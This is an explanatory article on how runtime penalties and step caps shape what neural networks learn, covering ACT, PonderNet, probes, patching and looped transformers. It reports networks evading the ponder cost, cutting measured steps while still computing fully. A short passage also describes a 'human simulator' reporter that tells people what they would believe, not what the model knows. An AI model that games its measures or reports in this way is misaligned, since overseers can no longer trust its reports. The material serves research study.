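# Do runtime penalties push neural networks to reuse internal representations or to take shortcuts?

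## What do runtime penalty, reuse and shortcut mean here?

A runtime penalty is any pressure during training that makes a neural network use less computation per answer. The usual aim is to make the network cheaper to run, for example by having it stop early on easy inputs. But the penalty may also change what the network learns, and it is not obvious how. The network can reuse a result it has already computed instead of deriving it again, or it can take a shortcut, such as a crude rule that happens to give the right answers on the training examples. Both reduce computation and can leave training accuracy perfect, so engineers can't tell them apart from the two numbers they usually watch.

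### Layers, loops and budgets

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines the numbers using learned weights, and passes on a new vector. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The hidden state is the vector the network holds between two layers for one input position, such as a word or a bit. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. If engineers add another term to the loss, training pushes that term down too.

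Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer layer first lets each position draw on the hidden states of other positions (attention) and then transforms each position's state separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so the state after layer ten is the encoded input plus the outputs of layers one to ten. Reuse is possible because a result from layer three is still in that sum when layer nine runs, unless something in between has cancelled it.

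A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, so it can compute for longer without adding weights. Language models can also compute for longer by writing a chain of thought, which is the reasoning before the answer. The budget is the number of steps, layers, loops or tokens (the word pieces a language model writes) that a network may use on an input.

### A price, a cap, or a reward for finishing early

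One way to limit computation is to add a runtime penalty to the training loss, a term that grows with the number of steps the network takes. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added such a term, called the ponder cost, to the loss of recurrent networks, which apply the same update repeatedly. Each network also had a halting gate, a small learned unit that determines after each step whether to stop. Every avoidable step raises the loss, but the network can still take more steps on a hard input if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. If the penalty is too large, accuracy falls. Some of Graves's networks took about the same number of steps however hard the input was, and their errors rose steeply with difficulty.

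Unlike a runtime penalty, a hard cap of, say, eight steps prevents the network from taking a ninth but doesn't reward it for finishing in three. Graves's networks also had a cap, usually of 100 steps, but after training they stopped so far short of it that the cap had no effect, and all the pressure to use fewer steps came from the penalty.

Engineers can also train a network to answer early or briefly. They may grade an early exit, which is an answer read from an intermediate layer or loop so that the remaining ones need not run. Or they may reward a language model for reaching the right answer in few written tokens. These methods put pressure on when the answer appears or how much text precedes it, but not necessarily on the total amount of computation. A model that writes 20 tokens instead of 200 still runs all its layers for each token.

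Evidence about one of these limits does not automatically carry over to another, so a finding about caps is at best a hint about penalties. Even the same cap can produce quite different networks, depending on which positions the loss grades. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to follow a small state machine through 32 input symbols, with one loop per symbol. When the loss graded only the last position, the models' answers there were always right at loop 32, but only 22% of them were still right when the models kept running to loop 64. When the loss graded one randomly chosen position per example instead, 99.8% were still right at loop 64. The budget and the number of graded positions were the same in both cases.

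### Eight bits in two steps

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The simple way to find it is to go through the string one bit at a time and keep a running parity, which flips at every one:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

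That takes eight steps. A network with eight steps may or may not use this method. In the parity experiments of *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), for example, a looped transformer gets as many loops as there are bits, but the loss is computed only from the answer after the last loop, so the partial parities have no targets. Suppose a network does learn the one-bit-per-step method, and its trainers then allow it only two steps.

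The network may process four bits per step. It then has the running parity at position 4 after step one and at position 8 after step two, and both are 1. This is compression, in which the network follows the same sequence of intermediate results but completes more of them per step. Graves suspected that a higher runtime penalty had this effect on parity, making the network handle larger chunks of the input at each step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured compression under a cap on the number of loops. On a related task, looped transformers with half as many loops solved twice as many positions in each loop.

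Reuse means that later computation, or an answer head (the output part that turns a hidden state into an answer), reads a result the network has already computed instead of deriving it again. Suppose an earlier question required the parity of the first six bits, and the result, 0, is still in the hidden state. The network can then read that result and add the last two bits at one per step, as before, which gives 0 and then 1, so two steps are enough. A network that only has to find the parity of eight fresh bits in two steps has no such result to read. A runtime penalty can therefore favour reuse only where another part of the task has already computed the result.

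Suppose the last six bits of every training string happen to contain an even number of ones, as they do in the table. Then the parity of the first two bits is always the right answer, and two steps are enough. This is a shortcut, a rule that takes less computation and matches the right answers on the training data but fails on inputs that differ from it. If the last bit of the string changes from 1 to 0, the correct parity becomes 0, but the rule still gives 1.

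The last possibility is evasion, in which the measured computation falls but the actual computation does not, so the network still takes all eight steps. Graves ran into this with a penalty on the expected number of steps, which weights each possible stopping point by its probability. In a hypothetical example, the gate gives a probability of 0.98 to stopping after step one and 0.02 to stopping after step eight. The expected number is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.14 steps, which is under a limit of two even though all eight steps run. The final answer averages the outputs of the steps using the same probabilities, so the output of step eight would normally have little effect. The networks got around this by making the numbers in the late output much larger than those in the early one.

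These four responses do not cover everything a network could do. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer that finds parity in a single layer. Attention adds up the ones at all positions at once, and the rest of the layer checks whether the total is odd. This is not compression, because the network never computes a running parity, and it is not a shortcut in the sense used above, because the method is correct. Liu and colleagues call it a shortcut because they use the word for any network that reproduces a step-by-step process exactly with far fewer layers than steps. The two senses are somewhat related, since the shallow solutions that their transformers learned in practice often failed on lengths and kinds of input that were missing from training.

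### Telling the responses apart

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a trained network's hidden states to see whether a weighted sum of the numbers in them reveals some quantity. To look for the running parity at position 6, researchers would collect the hidden states after step 6 for many strings, fit the probe's weights on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe scores well, the running parity is readable from the hidden states. Parity suits this method because no weighted sum of the raw bits yields it, so a linear probe that finds it in a hidden state cannot have computed it from a plain copy of the input.

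More flexible probes are less trustworthy, so a probe needs a control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and measured how well a probe could learn those labels, which it can do only by memorising them. On the real task of naming a word's part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network probe scored 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Because the neural probe can memorise so well, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the hidden states than it seems.

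Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a result is present, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present tense in the networks' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

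*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why deleting the direction a probe found and checking whether performance drops cannot settle whether a network uses the information. Suppose a hidden state holds the same bit in two coordinates, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe but leaves the second copy. If the network was using the second copy, its output does not change, and one would wrongly conclude that it never needed the bit. Real networks behave in much the same way. In one small network that Jiang trained on running parity, a probe scored 98.7% before the deletion, and a newly fitted one scored 98.8% after it.

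Activation patching is a better test of whether a network uses a stored value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how researchers run the network on one input, save some of its internal values, then run it on a similar input with the corresponding values overwritten by the saved ones, and see how the output changes. For parity, take the string in the table and a second string that differs only in its first bit, 00110101. The running parity at position 6 is 0 for the table's string and 1 for the other, and the final answers are 1 and 0. Suppose we run the second string and, after step six, replace its hidden state with the one from the first. If the last two steps work from the stored parity, the answer changes from 0 to 1 even though the input is the same.

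However, overwriting the whole hidden state can transfer more than the running parity. If the state also contains a copy of the first six bits, the swap transfers that copy too, and the last steps could be recomputing the parity from it. One remedy, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to overwrite only the component that the probe reads. It also helps to repeat the swap with a string whose early bits differ but whose running parity is the same, in which case the answer should not change.

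A patch that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that does. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails, so a component can matter even if patching it alone changes nothing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found more generally that the effect of patching one component depends on the state of the others, which hides the importance of some components and exaggerates that of others. Patching results also may not hold for kinds of inputs the researchers didn't try.

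To test whether a network has learned the right rule, researchers measure its accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, such as longer strings or strings without the accidental pattern. Probes and patches give little evidence about this. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers, on parity and on adding one to a binary number, until every one was perfect on inputs like those in training, but on longer inputs their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy still ranged from 10% to 95%.

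However, failure on longer inputs does not by itself prove that a network uses a shortcut. A network that handles four bits per step will get a twelve-bit string wrong if it still has only two steps, even if its rule is correct. A fair comparison therefore has to allow more steps for longer inputs. Success is also limited evidence, because a shortcut passes any test in which the accidental pattern still holds.

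This last test is the hardest one to run in the AI alignment problem that gives the question much of its interest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a predictor, a model that forecasts what a camera will show, and a reporter, an added part that answers people's questions about what the predictor has inferred. The reporter might be a direct translator, which maps the predictor's internal state into answers, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the forecast video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Their answers differ where, for example, someone has tampered with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, and in those cases nobody has reliable answers to grade against. A direct translator is an instance of reuse, so the hope that a time penalty would select it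 depends on whether such penalties favour reuse over other ways of saving time.

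## How is a network charged for the time it spends computing?

A time penalty can favour reuse only through the changes it causes in the network during training. The simplest case is Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), because one can work out the effect of its ponder cost by hand.

### How the network stops

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once for each input. With ACT it can update several times before it moves on. After each update, the halting gate turns the hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, the halting activation. The network keeps a running total of these activations and stops as soon as the total reaches 0.99. (The threshold is slightly below 1 because an activation never quite reaches 1, so with a threshold of exactly 1 no network could stop after a single step.)

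Suppose the activations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Step | Activation | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network takes three steps. The first two activations add up to 0.7, and the remainder, 0.3, replaces the third activation so that the weights sum to 1. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs from the three steps, and the state it carries to the next input is the weighted average of the three hidden states.

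Averaging hidden states is odd, since a blend of two half-finished calculations may not be a meaningful state. Graves chose it because the average changes smoothly with the activations, so ordinary gradient training can adjust them, whereas choosing a stopping point at random would add noise. Graves also expected training to gradually put nearly all the weight on one step, which would make the blending harmless.

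The ponder cost for one input is the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. The costs of all the inputs in a sequence add up, and the training loss becomes

loss = task loss + τ × ponder cost

where τ (tau) is a penalty weight that engineers choose before training. With τ = 0.01, the input in the example adds 0.033 to the loss.

### What the gradient pushes on

The number of steps is a whole number, so a tiny change to the network's weights usually doesn't change it. It therefore has no useful gradient, and training treats it as a constant. Training instead lowers the remainder, which equals 1 minus the sum of all the activations before the last. Raising any of those activations by 0.1 lowers the ponder cost by 0.1. The last activation gets no gradient because it appears in neither the ponder cost nor the weights given to each step.

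Suppose training raises the first activation in the example while the others stay the same. At 0.58, the total after two steps is 0.98, just short of the threshold, so the network takes a third step and the ponder cost is 3.02. At 0.59, the total reaches 0.99 and the network stops after two steps. The remainder is then 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, and the ponder cost drops to 2.41. The gradient does not reflect this drop. Training reaches it only because lowering the remainder also raises the two-step total toward the threshold.

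The task loss usually opposes the time penalty, because raising an early activation moves weight from the last output to an earlier one. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), who built ACT into image classifiers in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, explain that later outputs tend to be better. An early activation stops rising when giving that step slightly more weight would increase the task loss as much as it reduces the time penalty, which is scaled by τ.

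The penalty therefore depends on the network only through the halting activations. For the same activations, it is the same whether the state behind them holds a stored result, the parity of eight bits or a guess that happens to be right. A network can lower its ponder cost by reaching a good answer sooner, by any method, or by halting earlier with a worse answer. Which happens depends on the task loss and on what the network can easily learn.

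### Parity and four other tasks

In the parity experiment, Graves gave each network a vector of 64 elements all at once. A random number of them, from 1 to 64, were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. The network had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Graves trained 20 small networks for each value of τ. Without ACT, a network had only one step, and the mean error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%. Higher penalties gave worse results.

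Accurate networks with low penalties varied widely in how many steps they took, so the task evidently has many correct solutions with different running times. Some of the networks with the lowest penalties suddenly took many more steps once the input exceeded about 32 bits, which Graves interpreted as a sign of an inefficient method. At intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits, generally more slowly when the penalty τ was higher.

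This pattern fits Graves's conjecture that a higher penalty leads to larger chunks. But Graves measured only errors and step counts, not hidden states, so the experiment does not test the conjecture. A network that used some other fast method would produce the same slower growth.

On a logic task, each input held up to ten operations, such as AND and XOR, to apply in order. Networks without ACT got about 20% of the sequences wrong, while ACT networks with a penalty weight τ of 0.01 or less made almost no errors. With high penalties, the networks used only one step and behaved exactly like those without ACT. Errors in these one-step networks rose abruptly once an input had more than five operations. Graves suggested that five might be the most a network can learn as a single combined operation, and that it has to iterate beyond that. If so, the penalty weight can determine whether a network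 works through the operations or learns their combined result, although this too is a guess based on step counts and errors.

In the addition task, the networks kept a running sum of up to five numbers with up to five digits each, and they solved it at every τ that Graves tried. Higher penalties even reduced the number of training examples they needed. The most efficient networks took about one extra step per extra digit, as in long addition by hand, so in this case a stronger penalty went with a digit-by-digit procedure rather than larger chunks.

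Both tasks force the network to reuse earlier results, since it has to carry its last answer or its running sum forward to the next input. The earlier inputs are gone by then, so the network could not recompute the result even without a runtime penalty. This reuse therefore can't be attributed to the penalty. To test whether a penalty encourages reuse, an experiment would have to let the network either reuse a result or recompute it, and vary the size of the penalty.

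The gains were smaller on the last two tasks. When the networks sorted up to 15 numbers, ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. When they predicted the next character of Wikipedia text, ACT made little difference to accuracy. The networks took more steps at spaces, commas and full stops, but not on ID numbers, whose digits they could not have predicted anyway.

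### Expected steps are cheaper than real ones

ACT's penalty prevents the evasion that Graves encountered with a simpler penalty on the expected number of steps, though ACT's may look more roundabout.

The earlier hypothetical network, which runs for eight steps at an expected penalty of 1.14, can still give the answer computed at step eight. Its gate gives 0.98 at the first step, just below the threshold, then 0 for six steps, and then 1 at the eighth. If a positive output means "odd" and a negative one means "even", and the first step gives +1 and the eighth gives −100, then the weighted average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02, which means "even".

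With the same activations, ACT's own penalty would be eight steps plus a remainder of 0.02, or 8.02. This penalty counts steps, so a late step adds the same amount however small its weight. The evasion also depended on the averaging, because a very large output at step eight can dominate the output of step one only if the two are added together.

### PonderNet

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) brought back the probabilities but removed the averaging. Its gate gives the probability of stopping at a step if the network has not already stopped. With gate values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops at step one with probability 0.3, at step two with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and at step three with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The remaining 0.21 goes to later steps, whereas ACT would always have stopped at step three. After training, PonderNet stops at random at each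 step, with the gate's probability, and uses only the output of the step where it stops.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = Σ pₙ × (task loss at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ prior)

Here pₙ is the probability of stopping at step n. The first part is the expected task loss. Each step's output is scored separately, so the trick with the large late output no longer works. In the example above, the wrong answer at step one would have a weight of 0.98 in the loss, and no output at step eight could cancel it.

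The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The prior is a geometric distribution, in which the probability λ of stopping is the same at every step, so the average is 1/λ steps. The weight β sets how strongly the loss pulls the stopping probabilities towards the prior. Banino and colleagues wanted the network to try out different stopping times during training without running for longer than the prior suggests, rather than simply to minimise the number of steps.

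This penalty still resembles ACT's. If a network always stops at step n, and we ignore the upper limit on steps, the KL divergence is −ln λ − (n − 1) × ln(1 − λ). The first term is a fixed penalty for always stopping at the same step. The second grows by the same amount with every extra step, as ACT's penalty does. With β = 0.01, the value in the parity experiments, each extra step adds about 0.001 to the loss when the prior averages ten steps (λ = 0.1) and about 0.023 when it averages 1.1 steps (λ = 0.9).

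ACT penalizes a network for the steps it takes, while PonderNet penalizes it for departing from a chosen distribution of stopping times, called the prior. A prior that averages ten steps therefore does not require the network to take ten. Under PonderNet, a network that always stops at step three receives a smaller penalty than one that always stops at step ten. A network whose stopping times vary exactly as the prior does receives no penalty, although it takes ten steps on average.

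On the 64-element parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps. It failed only when the prior's average was about one step. When the prior's average was ten steps, PonderNet settled at roughly three.

Banino and colleagues also trained networks on vectors of 96 elements with 1 to 48 of them nonzero, then tested them with 49 to 96 nonzero. PonderNet was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet also increased its computation from about three steps to five. A rule that only fitted the training inputs would probably have failed this test, so the network seems to have learned something close to real parity under time pressure. But five steps are too few to process the elements one at a time, and nobody looked inside the network to find out how it computed the answer. The experiment also does not show that the penalty caused PonderNet's better result,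 since PonderNet differs from ACT in how it scores outputs as well as in what it penalizes.

A transformer with PonderNet and an earlier one with ACT both solved all 20 of the bAbI question-answering tasks. Their average errors were similar, at 0.15% and 0.29% respectively, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and ACT took 10,161.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Graves regarded sensitivity to τ as a weakness of ACT, and a value that works is not obvious in advance. Banino and colleagues tried 20 values from 0 to 0.02 on the parity task. ACT solved it at only a few of them, and results varied widely between random starting points. Graves's networks, however, did well on average across much of that range. The two experiments used different learning rates and step limits, so some of the apparent sensitivity may come from other training settings.

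The same τ can also have very different effects on different architectures. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added ACT to two recurrent image classifiers. With τ = 0.0002, one stopped after about 18 steps and the other after two. Raising τ to 0.5 made the first stop after three steps.

They trained the classifiers on ordinary photographs with slight noise and tested them on badly corrupted ones, so their results also give some idea of whether early stopping produces brittle rules. The first classifier's average accuracy was 50.6% with 18 steps and 49.9% with three. The second scored 50.4% with two steps under ACT, compared with 52.5% when it was allowed to run for about 24. The penalty lowered accuracy somewhat, but accuracy did not collapse on unfamiliar inputs, and the versions with ACT did better on some kinds of corruption, so a network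 that stops early has not necessarily learned a shortcut.

### The gap returns in language models

A similar gap between charged and actual steps appears in models much larger than Graves's, which had about 100 to 1,500 hidden units. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped transformers with up to 1.3 billion weights and at most eight loops. One group of models combined ACT's averaging with PonderNet's KL term. Judged by their gates, tokens needed 3.6 to 3.8 loops on average. But under the usual rule, which stops each token once 90% of its stopping probability is used up, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops.

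Such a rule depends on how much probability is left at the end, not on the average loop count. A token with 33% of its probability on the first loop and 18% on the last can have an average as low as 3.7 and still run all eight loops. The prior cannot be the reason, because a gate that matched it exactly would have reached 90% at loop six. Training had moved extra probability to the late loops while keeping the average low. This is evasion by the definition used here, although it did not require huge late outputs.

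Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which scored only the blend of all eight states. When they read the prediction from the last state alone, it was worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, almost the difference between their smallest and largest models. So the weight had not settled on one step, although Graves had expected it to, and no single state was good enough to stop at.

Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, made single states usable, but with β = 0.01 tokens still ran for more than six loops, even under a very lax stopping rule. This happened because the loss weights each loop by its stopping probability, so training mostly improves the loops where the gate is already likely to stop. With β = 0.1, the early loops produced useful predictions and tokens stopped after about three loops, so a strong enough penalty did change the computation.

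Even then, the reduction depended on how many texts the model generated at once. With 32, each pass had to continue until the token that needed the most loops was finished, which brought the figure back up to between 4.4 and 4.7.

### Would a fixed number of steps do as well?

ACT gives a network extra steps, lets their number vary with the input, and penalizes each one. To find out which of these matters, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Graves's parity and addition experiments with networks that had no gate or penalty and updated their state a fixed number of times per input.

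With a fixed two updates, a network solved 64-element parity after 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network needed 53,000 and used 1.81 updates on average. On addition, a fixed three updates worked, whereas the ACT network that used the fewest took about five. Networks with too few updates failed, and so did ACT when τ was 0.1 and the network made only one update. On these tasks, then, ACT's advantage over an ordinary network comes from extra computation, and the penalty does little more than set the amount. The result also makes Graves's conjecture about chunks less distinctive, because a network can find a two-step method for parity without a time penalty.

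Figurnov and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their classifiers had 33 residual units, which are small groups of layers, and ACT determined how many of them to run. For each τ they also trained a network with a fixed number of units close to the average that ACT had used:

| τ | Average units with ACT | Accuracy with ACT | Accuracy at fixed depth |
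|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 73.11% | 73.03% |
| 0.005 | 15.9 | 73.95% | 74.34% |
| 0.001 | 23.7 | 75.05% | 75.69% |
| 0.0005 | 27.9 | 75.37% | 75.88% |

The fixed networks did slightly better in three of the four cases. Unlike the steps of a recurrent network, each residual unit has its own weights, so units at the end of a block got too little training to become useful if they rarely ran. The saving from skipping them outweighed whatever they could add at first, so the penalty in effect removed them. Starting from a fully trained network and initially setting the gates to stop late helped to prevent this.

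ACT did better when the amount of computation could vary within an image. In spatially adaptive computation time, each position has its own halting activations, so the network can stop early on a patch of sky and continue on an animal. This was about as accurate as a fixed depth on images of the size used in training, and more accurate on larger images, for example 78.4% against 77.6%. The positions where the network used the most steps also matched fairly well with where people look, although the training data contained no eye movements.

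Some comparisons favour adaptive computation more clearly. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), the baseline always took three steps, the most that ACT used. ACT either got more answers exactly right or did equally well with fewer steps. In language models, Wu and colleagues shuffled the numbers of loops among the tokens, so that an easy token might get the loops meant for a hard one. This removed about two-fifths of their best models' advantage over a model trained with random numbers of loops, so the gate was directing some of the computation to where it helped. But their best models still did not beat one trained to always run three loops.

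A fixed schedule of loss weights can also apply time pressure, without a learned gate. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. For some models, they computed the loss on the answer after every loop and gave the early loops more weight. After training, they stopped looping on each problem as soon as the model's best answer was far enough ahead of its second best. These models reached 95% accuracy with 1.4 loops on average. Models with PonderNet-style gates needed 2.8 or more, partly because the gate also determines how much training each intermediate state gets.

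*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which keeps the gate and removes the penalty. The experiment used a language model with about 200 million weights, in which each of 12 layers could repeat itself several times. The early layers looped little and the later ones looped more, although Graves had assumed that networks would compute for as long as possible if time were not penalized. This suggests that a network can learn to distribute its steps unevenly without any penalty. However, these counts are expected steps calculated from the gate's probabilities, and the findings of Wu and colleagues are a good reason not to read them as steps saved.

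### Which models still use halting gates?

ACT and PonderNet are now mostly of historical interest, but variants of their gates remain in use. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) lists several recent examples. Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, has a gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) has small units that set how many loops each token gets, and Think-at-Hard (2025) determines for each token whether to iterate again. AdaPonderLM (2026) combines a gate at each loop with a penalty on pondering.

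A model can have a gate without a runtime penalty, though. Ouro's first stage of training uses a uniform prior, which favours no loop over any other. In the second stage, the developers freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to predict whether another loop would improve the model's prediction, so this stage can change when the model stops but not how it computes. The trained gate is not always better than a simple rule. Popescu and colleagues compared it with rules such as stopping when the hidden state barely changes, on two Ouro models and six benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, though many of the differences were small.

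AdaPonderLM is the only model on the list with an explicit ponder penalty. Wu and colleagues report that it uses about a tenth fewer loops and predicts text about as well as before.

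## Does a tighter budget change the algorithm a network learns?

Fojo and colleagues' recurrent networks learned parity in two updates without a ponder cost, so a hard cap alone can lead a network to a fast method. Caps are also easier to study than penalties, because every network trained under the same cap takes the same number of steps. The most informative tasks are those in which each result seems to depend on the one before it. If the cap leaves too few steps to process the items one at a time, the network has to use another method, and in theory there are several.

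### One at a time, in a scan, or all at once

Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles a row of objects, and the task is to give their order after every shuffle. This is a word problem on a group, which is a set of reversible operations, any two of which combine into another operation in the set. Parity is the smallest case, in which a 1 swaps two objects and a 0 leaves them alone.

The obvious method applies one shuffle per step, so n shuffles take n steps. A parallel scan is much faster. It relies on the fact that one can combine shuffles 3 and 4 without knowing the result of shuffles 1 and 2. In the first round, every position combines its own shuffle with the one just before it. In the second round, it combines that result with the result from two places back, so it now covers four shuffles, and after the third round it covers eight. For the string 10110101, the scan goes like this:

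| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of last 2 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of last 4 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of last 8 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the running parity. Three rounds are enough for 8 bits, five for 32 and ten for 1,000. A scan is a different algorithm from the one-bit-per-step method, not a compressed version of it, because most of its intermediate results differ. For example, after the second round, position 8 holds the parity of bits 5 to 8, which the one-bit-per-step method never computes.

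Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run such a scan for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), 32 layers are enough to recognise any pattern that such a machine can check in strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000, which is roughly four more layers each time the length doubles. In the paper's experiments, logarithmic growth in depth was both necessary and sufficient for transformers to learn the hard patterns.

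Some tasks need even fewer layers. Parity needs only a single layer, which counts the 1s, and Liu and colleagues showed that many other automata also have solutions whose depth does not grow with the input. Krohn and Rhodes proved in the 1960s that these automata can be broken down into counters that wrap around and simple memory cells. One transformer layer can simulate either component, and the total number of layers depends on how many states the automaton has.

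This works only for what mathematicians call solvable automata, which include shuffles of four objects but not of five. For shuffles of five, no transformer of constant depth and reasonable size can work at every length unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which Liu and colleagues considered unlikely.

All these fast solutions, which Liu and colleagues call shortcuts, are exactly correct, but the solutions that networks learn in training may not be. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 automata. The transformers had at most 16 layers, too few to process the inputs one at a time. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind.

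The transformers were less accurate on strings whose number of ones was rare in training, and much less accurate on longer strings. This is consistent with a layer finding parity by counting, since the rest of the layer then has to distinguish odd counts from even ones and may learn to do so separately for each count. A string of 100 random bits hardly ever contains more than 65 ones, so a network trained on such strings gets no training on a count of 80. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one bit at a time, made no errors on either kind of string, and neither did a transformer that Liu and colleagues had trained to write out each intermediate state.

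The fast method is weak because it relies on a count, which can take values that never came up in training. The running parity has only two values, and nearly every training string includes both.

Liu and colleagues did not try to determine which fast method each network had found. Li, Guo and Andreas investigated this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), using probes and patches at each layer of language models that they had trained or fine-tuned to track shuffles. With each layer, a one-at-a-time method would make the correct order readable at one more position, while a scan would double the number of such positions.

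The models had learned one of two versions of a scan. In one version, the model first determines whether the shuffles so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps, a parity problem that takes only a few layers, and then uses a scan to find the rest of the answer. This version sometimes did considerably worse on long sequences. Which version a model learned depended largely on chance, although Li and colleagues could influence it with a preliminary training task. They found no sign that any model applied the shuffles one at a time, even where theory allowed it.

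### Half the loops, twice the speed

Looped transformers tend to solve the same problems quite differently. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the 24 shuffles of four objects, the 60 shuffles of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps, all 120 shuffles of five objects, addition modulo 60, and parity. The networks had up to 25 million weights. They computed the loss on the answers at all positions, but only after the last loop.

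Zhang and colleagues followed the computation by applying each network's own output head after every loop. They recorded each position's convergence time, the loop by which its answer had settled. The answers settled from left to right. At any moment, the positions up to a certain point were correct and the later ones were not. This boundary, the frontier, moved at a steady speed.

That speed depended on the budget. Zhang and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 32 shuffles and set the number of loops in proportion to the length. For four objects and sequences of 32, the median speeds were:

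| Loops | Positions to solve per loop | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 |

The frontier reaches position 8 after loop 8 with 32 loops, after loop 4 with 16 loops, and after loop 2 with eight loops. Across 23 networks and an eightfold range of budgets, the frontier's speed was proportional to the required speed raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean that halving the loops doubles the speed.

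The most surprising result is that the networks with 64 loops spread the work over all 64, although the loss did not reward slowness. The second row shows that the same block can learn to solve one position per loop, so these networks could have finished after 32 loops and done nothing for the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to a bias in training towards simple solutions, since a block that makes less progress per loop has an easier function to learn. A ponder cost would penalize this slowness, so it might speed up networks that a loose cap leaves slow. These experiments cannot confirm that, because none of the networks was penalized for the loops it used.

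Zhang and colleagues also changed the budget of networks they had already trained. They made two copies of each network, tightened the budget of one and continued to train both. The copy with the tighter budget always became faster than the other. Four networks that had tracked four objects at one position per loop averaged 2.4 positions per loop under a much tighter budget. Four that had started under the tight budget slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 when they got one loop per position. Since both copies of a network started with the same weights, the budget must have caused the change.

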